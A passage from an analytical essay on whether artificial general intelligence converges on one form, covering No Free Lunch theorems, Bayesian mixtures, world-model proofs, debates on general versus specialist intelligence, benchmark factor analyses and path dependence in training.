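Treating all possible problems as equally likely might avoid the choice of machine, but every learner would then have the same average error on examples it has not yet seen. The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, prove this for learning from labelled examples. If there are two labels, the average error is 50 percent, the same as for tossing a coin.

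A small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and each is labeled "yes" or "no". There are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table compares a learner that always guesses the same label as B with one that always guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
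| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. No learner could do better, because whatever labels it is given for A and B, exactly two of the eight labellings match them, and those two give C different labels.

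Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against truly general AI. But the theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since a specialist also averages 50 percent over all eight labellings. If every problem were equally likely, all learners, general or narrow, would perform equally well on average.

We have good reason to think that problems are not equally likely. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) observe that assuming a uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, someone who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would have to think a green one just as likely tomorrow, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) put it in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Wolpert (2020) does not recommend the assumption either, and describes it in *What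 is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as a tool for proving other results.

Learners can be ranked again if some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose "yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no" each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six labellings have a probability of 1/12 each. "Same as B" is then right with probability $1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3$, and "opposite of B" with probability 1/3. But unequal probabilities don't always produce a ranking. If A and B always have the same label but C is still a coin toss, every learner is again right 50 percent of the time, even though half of the labellings have become impossible.

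The ranking depends on the prior, so we still have to choose one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no learner that works from data alone can be universal, because each must have some inductive bias. They point out that many standard methods are not meant to work from data alone. In cross-validation, for instance, you hold back some of the data, train several candidate models on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the held-back part. This method can be applied to any set of candidates, but someone has to supply them. Two teams could therefore use the same method and get different results because they chose different candidates.

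In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for a single preference. They argue that real data are highly structured, that very different subjects share much of this structure, and that neural networks already favour it. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels belong together, but in these pictures a pixel's position meant nothing. The networks still made good predictions, and the researchers could explain almost all of this success by the networks' preference for simple solutions.

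They found the same bias towards simplicity in language models. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained networks with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

This is good evidence that one learner can be useful for many problems, but much weaker evidence that there is one best learner. A convolutional network and a language model may both be biased toward simple solutions and still differ in which solutions are simple for them. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard transformers do a limited amount of computing for each input, which prevents them from carrying out many procedures that have very short programs. A rule can therefore be simple for an ordinary computer but impossible for a standard transformer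 to carry out, which is a practical case of the reference machine problem.

Even two learners with the same preference for simple rules can reach different conclusions if they see different examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, all of which start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", and it gets the other eight wrong. A learner with the same preference that sees a random selection of the strings will probably find the correct rule.

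### Combining the candidates

If no single learner is best for everything, a system might combine several with almost no loss in performance. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with a small image network that did well on small collections of pictures and a vision transformer that did well on large ones. They combined the two networks' outputs and penalized reliance on the transformer. The combination did about as well as the better network on both small and large collections.

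There is a mathematical guarantee for predictors. Suppose three weather forecasters each give a probability of rain every day. We measure their errors with the loss from the earlier photograph example, but use base-2 logarithms, so the unit is the bit. A forecaster loses 1 bit for giving a probability of 1/2 to what happened, and 3 bits for giving it 1/8. Multiplying the probabilities that forecaster $i$ gave to what happened each day gives the probability $\nu_i(x)$ that the forecaster assigned to the whole record $x$, and the total loss is $-\log_2 \nu_i(x)$.

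A Bayesian mixture gives each forecaster a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average $\xi(x) = w_1\nu_1(x) + w_2\nu_2(x) + w_3\nu_3(x)$. In day-to-day use, this means that forecasters who have done well so far get more say. (AIXI uses the same kind of average, with environments in place of forecasters.) None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

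$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \nu_i(x) - \log_2 w_i$$

So the mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits more than forecaster $i$ over all days combined. With three equal weights, this is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the best forecaster loses 400 bits over 1,000 days, the mixture loses at most about 401.58, and we don't need to know in advance which forecaster is best.

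This is a real argument for one general system, and people who want to merge all AIs into one can cite it. It also supports convergence. Suppose two teams mix the same three forecasters, one with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Each forecaster's weights differ by at most a factor of eight, so the teams' total losses can differ by at most 3 bits, however long they continue. For the same reason, changing the reference machine has little effect on an ideal predictor's total loss.

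The guarantee doesn't account for the computation required. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors loses at most about 20 bits to the best of them, but it has to run all million. AIXI's mixture has infinitely many members. A system with limited computing power has to leave most candidates out, and the bound doesn't limit how much it can lose to the ones it leaves out.

The bound also leaves out actions that cannot be undone. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" You get the note whenever you answer yes, so after twelve rounds you will surely say yes again. But if you say yes in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots you. Suppose one of our million predictors had foreseen this. It agreed with all the others for the first twelve rounds, so it still has a weight of only one in a million. A player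 who relies on the mixture therefore says yes and dies, although the mixture loses only about 20 bits more than that predictor in the thirteenth round, which the bound allows.

### What every capable agent has to learn

The arguments so far start from an ideal agent. One can also ask what all capable agents must have in common. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training method.

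They define a world model as a set of transition probabilities, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, that the agent can see the whole state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of achieving a goal. If $\delta$ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least 90 percent of the best possible chance.

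Under these assumptions, someone who can only watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door sometimes opens when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to commit to one of two outcomes, either that the door will open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it will open more than 30 times. The robot succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs, so a capable robot will usually choose the more likely one. We then repeat the question with 40, 50 and so on, and we can estimate how often the door opens from the point at which the robot changes its choice. The robot could choose well only if its policy, the rule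 that determines its actions, contained this information.

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.011 at depth 5,001. Two agents this good at the same goals in the same environment must therefore agree to within about 0.21 at depth 51 and 0.021 at depth 5,001. As agents become able to carry out longer plans, their implied models of the environment must become more alike. This is a precise form of convergence and, unlike most claims of convergence, it has been proved.

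Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. This is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is far simpler than a warehouse, let alone a city.

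Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no world model at all. For other agents, the theorem only loosely constrains their models of rare events, such as a brake failure, which may be the events that matter most. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.007, so one agent's behaviour could be consistent with the event never happening and another's with it happening several times as often as it does.

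Agents can also differ in what they have learned about causes. Suppose a boiler's pressure and the needle on its gauge always change in the same step. An agent can predict both perfectly without having learned which one drives the other, so two agents with identical transition probabilities might respond differently if somebody moved the needle by hand. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that narrows this gap by showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough variety of changes in its environment must have learned the causal relations as well. So the more general we require an agent to be, the more it must have in common with other general agents.

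The agents must all have information about the world, but they needn't store or use it in the same way. Richens and colleagues recover the model from an agent's choices without looking inside the agent, and they say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning. One agent could simulate the future step by step, and another could rely on a huge number of learned habits. The theorem would apply to both if their choices were equally good.

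The theorem also takes the list of states as given. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state, which is closer to real life. But builders still have to choose what their systems should keep track of, or let training determine it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for the decisions being made. The warehouse robot and the contract-review program could each have an excellent model of its own environment, and the two models might have almost nothing in common.

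## Whether intelligence is general or a set of specialisms

A warehouse robot and a contract-review program need different knowledge, but one system might be able to learn both jobs. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether any intelligence, including ours, is general in this way. LeCun told a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

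His main example was chess. Playing well means looking ahead through many sequences of moves, and people don't have the memory for it, so computers beat us easily. Computers also mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose paper LeCun co-wrote, explain it by evolution. Movement feels easy to us and chess feels hard because our ancestors' survival depended on movement but not on chess.

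Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He granted that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, may not play perfectly, but he was impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

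The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither man thinks people have universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which means doing well in every computable environment. Both accept that finite systems specialise, and that people have learned to do many things that evolution never prepared them for.

They do disagree about Hassabis's theoretical sense of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains could learn anything computable even with unlimited resources, but they mainly object that the question is irrelevant, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention. This objection seems right. A laptop with unlimited memory could also learn anything computable, by trying every possible program until one fitted the data. It would count as general even if it took longer than the age of the universe to learn to drive. We can't use a definition that includes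 such a laptop to work out which systems will match people at most kinds of work.

The remaining disagreement is about limited systems, and how far one system's learning can carry over to unfamiliar tasks with reasonable resources. If it carries over widely, one system could do most kinds of work; otherwise, we should expect specialists. Neither view depends on how good today's models are. In January 2026, a month after the exchange, Hassabis himself described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

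### The argument for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues made the full case for specialisation in February 2026. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Folding a protein here means predicting its three-dimensional shape. The argument has several premises, some much stronger than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him isn't particularly hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that human brains can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

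The chess example works well because people care about chess and have practised it for centuries. The point about functions is less persuasive. A function that takes ten yes-or-no answers and returns one has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. Almost all of them are arbitrary lists of 1,024 answers with no pattern, so nothing could learn one without seeing nearly every entry. We lose little by being unable to learn them, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves care only about useful tasks. The blind spots that matter are useful tasks that people do badly, such as drawing conclusions from data with thousands of variables.

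The next premise is that resources are finite. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument assumes that every task has to be learned separately. Suppose there are 100 tasks that each take ten days to learn, and that eight of those days go on groundwork that all the tasks share. Learning them separately takes 1,000 days, but a learner who does the groundwork once needs only $8 + 100 \times 2 = 208$ days. Somebody who needs only one of the tasks should still train a specialist, which takes ten days. The premise therefore depends on how much useful tasks have in common, which we can't learn by counting them.

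Another argument for specialisation is that planning is difficult. Computer scientists have shown that even simple planning problems become intractable in the worst case, and a specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. But a broad system doesn't have to solve the worst cases either. It has to handle situations that actually occur, such as those involving warehouses or contracts, and people manage many of these with rough plans.

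### Negative transfer

The most specific reason to expect specialists to win is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues take the idea from Sebastian Ruder's 2017 overview of multi-task learning. Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, but it can hurt when they compete for room in the network or push the same weights in different directions.

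A very small model shows both effects. Suppose it predicts delivery times in two towns and has only one weight, which is its prediction for both towns. The true average is 30 minutes in one town and 34 in the other. Each delivery in the first town pulls the weight towards 30, and each delivery in the second pulls it towards 34, so it settles near 32 and is off by about two minutes in each town. Separate models for each town would predict both averages correctly if they had enough data.

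With little data, however, sharing can help. Suppose individual delivery times vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and we have $n$ deliveries from each town. If $d$ is the difference between the two true averages, the expected squared errors in estimating a town's average are

$$\text{separate: } \frac{10^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } \frac{10^2}{2n} + \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

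The shared model has twice as much data, which halves the error from chance, but treating different towns as the same adds a fixed error.

| Difference between towns | Deliveries per town | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 400 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

The shared model performs best only in the first row, where the towns are similar and data are scarce. Roughly these conditions favour a generalist, and the third row shows why a specialist may overtake it as data accumulate.

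A slightly larger model can avoid this choice. If we give it each delivery's town and a second weight to add for the second town, it can learn 30 minutes for the first town and 4 minutes more for the second. If it also starts with a mild bias toward small differences, it will treat the towns as similar while data are scarce and separate them as evidence builds up. Whether negative transfer occurs therefore depends partly on the model's capacity and whether it can tell the tasks apart. Large models have a lot of capacity, though not an unlimited amount, and a user's request usually makes the task clear.

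Goldfeder and colleagues concede most of this. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by routing different inputs to different parts of the network. This exception is big because if one model can contain both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, there may be no need for two AIs. The remaining argument is about the drawbacks of putting both in the same model. Someone who expects one general system could accept every premise about specialisation and say that the specialists will be parts of it.

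### Specialists and generalists in practice

The best example for specialism is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structure. Its architecture and training were designed for that one problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues credit this focus with its dramatic gains in accuracy. They call it plausible that a general model with the same protein data, computing power and engineering effort would have done worse. It may well be, but they don't report such a comparison, and AlphaFold's success alone doesn't show it. A fair comparison would also have to count the other things the general model could do.

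DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero therefore used a general method to produce specialised networks, much like the warehouse robot and the contract-review program when both run the same learning program.

General models trained to predict the next word in fairly unselected web text overtook the specialised programs that had dominated language processing, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes why this was possible. Tasks such as summarising an article or judging whether a review is favourable can all be written as questions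 and answers in ordinary text, so a model that gets better at predicting text gets better at all of them. Some specialised models remained, including two for programming that Epoch AI mentions, but it considered them exceptions among models built to do everything.

The delivery example suggests a reason for the difference between these fields. Summarising and translating are like neighbouring towns because both depend on knowing what sentences mean, which is little help in working out the shape of a protein. If this explanation is right, general systems should win where tasks share most of their groundwork, and specialists should last longest where a field has plenty of its own data and little in common with other fields.

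Goldfeder and colleagues try to reconcile specialisation with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They accept the lesson but say it concerns how much expertise engineers need, not how narrowly a system should focus. As computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The two claims are compatible, but more computing power also gives a general model more capacity, which reduces one of the disadvantages of breadth.

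Those who see intelligence as a set of specialisms also draw on ecology and economics. An animal with traits suited to many environments isn't the best suited to any of them, and firms that perform badly disappear. But markets don't always reward the narrowest product, because a buyer may prefer one assistant to ten slightly better specialists, especially for jobs that mix several kinds of work.

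### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI could adapt until it exceeded people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that are beyond human ability. The proposal would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by how many it already has.

This goal is less specialised than the slogan about laundry suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would be general by most ordinary standards, and Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which is a definition of general intelligence. Unlike Chollet, they refuse to call such a system general and do not want people as the benchmark. Their view of learning is therefore fairly close to Hassabis's. In their account, the system specialises afterwards,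 when it concentrates on a particular job.

The definition also leaves open whether one system has to keep all its skills. One SAI might learn protein folding, then laundry, and end up superhuman at both. Another might lose its skill at protein folding while learning laundry. A third might make a copy of itself for each job. All three adapt equally quickly, but the first results in one broad system and the third in many narrow ones.

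Speed of learning is also hard to measure, because a system that learns languages quickly may be slow to learn carpentry. To say which of two systems adapts faster overall, we need a list of tasks and a weight for each. Goldfeder and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem, as they object that definitions based on performance need an ever-growing list of tasks to test. They restrict the list to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define that term.

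The emphasis on learning identifies an ability that current models lack. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still can't learn from experience. A model that is good at thousands of tasks but can't learn a new one on the job would do well on many tests of AGI but badly by the standard of SAI.

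LeCun and his co-authors don't expect models that write text one piece at a time to achieve general intelligence because, they argue, errors build up. If each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is about 37 percent after 100 steps and less than 0.01 percent after 1,000. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. The formula no longer applies where a model can run its code, detect a failure and try again, so this is a weak argument against general systems of that type.

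### Whether abilities rise together

Language models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, whereas we would expect them to do relatively badly in others if competition between tasks were the main influence on today's models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Models with higher scores on one test tended to have higher scores on every other test. The average correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. For people who take a range of mental tests, it is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

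Researchers summarise results like these with a common factor, a single score for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the differences on all the tests. In the simplest case, every pair among $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, and the largest component (one standard version of a common factor) accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component still explains 20 percent of the variance in scores, because each of the five components explains an equal share. If the tests correlate with one another at 0.71, it explains 77 percent.

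Several newer analyses also found strong factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gathered scores for 39 models on 14 tests, but only 19 models had results on all five of the main tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor across ten tests in 156 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) looked only at creativity, and its factor was almost as strong without the storytelling tests. Epoch AI used a wider and more recent set of tests and found the weakest factor in the table.

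| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 percent |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5 percent |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ and the choice of tests and models has a large effect. None of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's study involved spatial ability, for instance. They admit that this may have inflated their figure, and they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" for that reason. The range of models matters too. In a separate analysis of correlations between tests, Epoch AI points out that models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will rank in much the same order on almost any test, because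 the older models are worse at everything.

### What a common factor might mean

Kearns argues, using scores from a public leaderboard of language models, that the common factor mostly reflects the models' size. Ordinary factor analysis treats models like people and ignores their size, so the effect of size can appear in the results as an ability. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence test scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the alternative fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method that replaces size with abilities extracted from other test scores.

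Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the correlation between the factor and the number of weights was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in factor scores ($0.54^2 \approx 0.29$). Scores also rose much faster with size below about 10 billion weights than above. However, the number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model can be trained on a great deal of text.

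The common factor may also reflect progress over time, since newer models benefit from better data, better methods and more computing power all at once, which raises their scores on every test. Krakauer estimated this trend for each test and subtracted it, leaving only how far each model was ahead of or behind others of its time. The share explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. A strong factor remains even among models of the same date, but the developers whose models were ahead may simply have had more money.

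Many of the models are also related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website where people upload fine-tuned copies of other people's models. Their final step in removing near-duplicates was to discard models with similar names and the same number of weights. But models with different names can still share a base model, so the 591 models are probably not 591 independent pieces of evidence.

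Even if we could correct for size, date and ancestry, a common factor wouldn't have to reflect a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose there are 100 small abilities that vary independently, and each test depends equally on 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so their correlation will be about $36/60 = 0.6$. Every test will correlate with every other, and a factor analysis will find a strong common factor, even though there is no general ability behind it.

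Epoch AI draws a similar distinction between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them. Suppose one company splits \$10 million equally between mathematics and law, and a rival splits \$100 million the same way. The rival's model will be better at both, even if the money spent on mathematics did nothing for law, so the test scores would look much the same in either world.

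In the deep world, improving a model in any area makes it more general, and separate companies are improving the same thing. In the contingent world, models are alike because their developers are working through the same list of tasks, and the models could grow apart if the developers chose different lists. Epoch AI suggests testing a model on something unusual that nobody trained it for and seeing whether the result still follows the common factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the companies trained their models for.

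Krakauer thinks the common factor has already begun to break up. On four tests, the first component explained 92 percent of variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for the next six months and 64 percent after that, when models that reason at length before answering had arrived. But the last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm it. When he instead added models one by one to a growing list, the share stayed above 90 percent. Models released within a few months of each other also differ less in overall strength, which tends to lower the correlations between tests even if nothing about the models' abilities has changed.

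He also looked for specialisation underneath the common factor, by subtracting the factor and examining what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of tests then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. This sounds like evidence of trade-offs, but arithmetic alone produces almost the same number. All five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, so after the subtraction each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its expected level on one test has to be below it on another. If the leftovers have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the variance of their sum is

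$$5\sigma^2 + 20\,\bar r\,\sigma^2 = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \bar r = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

We would get an average close to −0.25 whether or not the models had specialised.

The pattern within that average might still mean something. Scores on competition mathematics were correlated with scores on advanced science questions, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming exercises. Krakauer interprets this as a difference between reasoning and carrying out procedures. It could also be a difference between harder and easier tests, since the best models were nearing the maximum score on the easier tests and could pull ahead only on the harder ones.

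### Uneven abilities

A strong common factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test in words, and 10, 20 and 30 when the same test uses pictures. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the differences between the models, but every model scores 60 points lower with pictures. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so it misses any weakness they all share. Similarly, the g factor in people doesn't reflect our weakness at echolocation, because hardly anyone can do it. LeCun could therefore accept all the research on g and still call human intelligence specialised.

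Haznitrama and colleagues found a shared weakness of this kind when they gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people, in versions with words and with pictures. The models did better with words on all three. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, in which you work out the missing item in a grid of patterns. They got about 81 percent right with pictures and 43 or 44 percent with words, depending on the form of the answer. The size of this gap is uncertain because the picture and word results come from different groups of people solving different puzzles, and only nine people took the word version for each form of answer.

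Another test involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes unnecessarily. People lost points mainly because they forgot where they had looked, and came close to full marks when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989. The description contained nothing new, so GPT-5 could use the information properly only when it was in words.

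This supports LeCun's view that the human mixture of strengths is one of many possible mixtures. It gives less support to the view that AI systems will differ from one another, because all ten models were built in broadly the same way, by training on enormous amounts of text, and shared a bias toward text.

The leading models have different strengths. In a table that OpenAI published in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent, with both models using tools. Astra led on other tests. These results are consistent with the factor analyses. Across a wide range of models, overall strength explains most of the differences in scores, as it would in a comparison of schoolchildren with professional athletes. The best models are closer in overall strength, so their particular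 strengths can determine which one scores higher on a given test.

Some of those strengths seem to reflect what the developer wanted. Besides the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component, which was associated with skill at carrying out tasks on a computer and weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, but it matched Anthropic's known interest in programming agents. Epoch AI counts it as slight evidence for the contingent world. The pattern lasted across several releases, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4, but if it comes from Anthropic's priorities, Anthropic could remove it by spending more on mathematics and vision.

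## Path dependence and how training history shapes a system

Anthropic could change Claude's mix of strengths by spending its money differently, so the mix is not a great obstacle to a canonical form. Differences that nobody can remove afterwards would be a bigger obstacle. Some processes turn small accidents into lasting differences. A simple example is the Pólya urn, a game with coloured balls.

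An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. The chance that the first two draws are both red is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, and the chances of two blacks and of one of each are also 1/3. In longer runs, every possible number of reds is still equally likely, so after 100 draws you are as likely to have drawn red 3 times as 50 or 97 times. Yet the share of red settles down in every run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can change that share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. One run may settle near 23 percent red and another near 81 percent.

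The early draws count most. If the first ball is red, the average final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while drawing a red ball when there are already 1,000 balls raises it by less than 0.001. In AI, path dependence means the end state depends on contingent steps along the way as well as on the goal and the available data.

If we instead add a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, drawing red makes black more likely next time. The share of red then approaches one half in every run, even if the urn starts with 1,000 red balls and one black. Both games involve chance at every step, but path dependence also requires that a chance outcome make the same outcome more likely later.

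The result of training may or may not depend on where it starts. Both cases can occur in a network with a single weight, $w$, trained in small steps. If the loss is $(w-3)^2$, every run ends near 3. If the loss is $(w^2-1)^2$, there are two lowest points, at 1 and −1, with a hump between them. A run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1, while one that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. Both end with a loss of zero, so further training never brings them together. Large networks have a vast number of such low points, though many differ only in the order of the units.

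### The argument against a canonical AGI

Path dependence rules out a canonical form for AGI only if three premises are true:

1. The system that training produces depends on contingent history.
2. This dependence reaches features that matter to general intelligence, such as how a system handles unfamiliar problems.
3. It does not fade as systems grow, train for longer, or go through selection by developers and users.

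Path dependence supports the case for many forms of AGI only if accidents of training cause differences that last and that affect how a system thinks. Human fingerprints depend on accidents in the womb and last for life, but they have nothing to do with intelligence. A chess player's first teacher may affect how the player thinks about the game for a year or two, but that influence may fade with practice. Neither example is evidence against the view that all strong chess players end up thinking alike.

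### Starting weights and the order of the data

Training leaves several kinds of trace in a network, and most of them are short-lived. Many training programs move each weight according to a running average of recent gradients (the rates of change in the loss) instead of the latest gradient alone. If each step keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the old average, the influence of a gradient on that average halves after

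$$h = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \beta}$$

steps. That is about 7 steps when $\beta$ is 0.9 and 693 when it is 0.999. In their survey of such traces, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, contrast these averages with the order of the data, which acts over whole passes through the data, and with pre-trained weights, which affect everything fine-tuned from them. The route through the weights may have permanent effects, as in the example with two low points. They find no standard way to measure how much each of these matters, and researchers often leave out details that would help, such as whether they reset the running averages between stages of training.

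Researchers can isolate the effect of chance by training many networks on data that fit two different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Acceptable strings, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. Unacceptable ones, such as "(()))", met neither condition. A network could therefore label every training string correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different labels only to strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, and the training data contained none of these.

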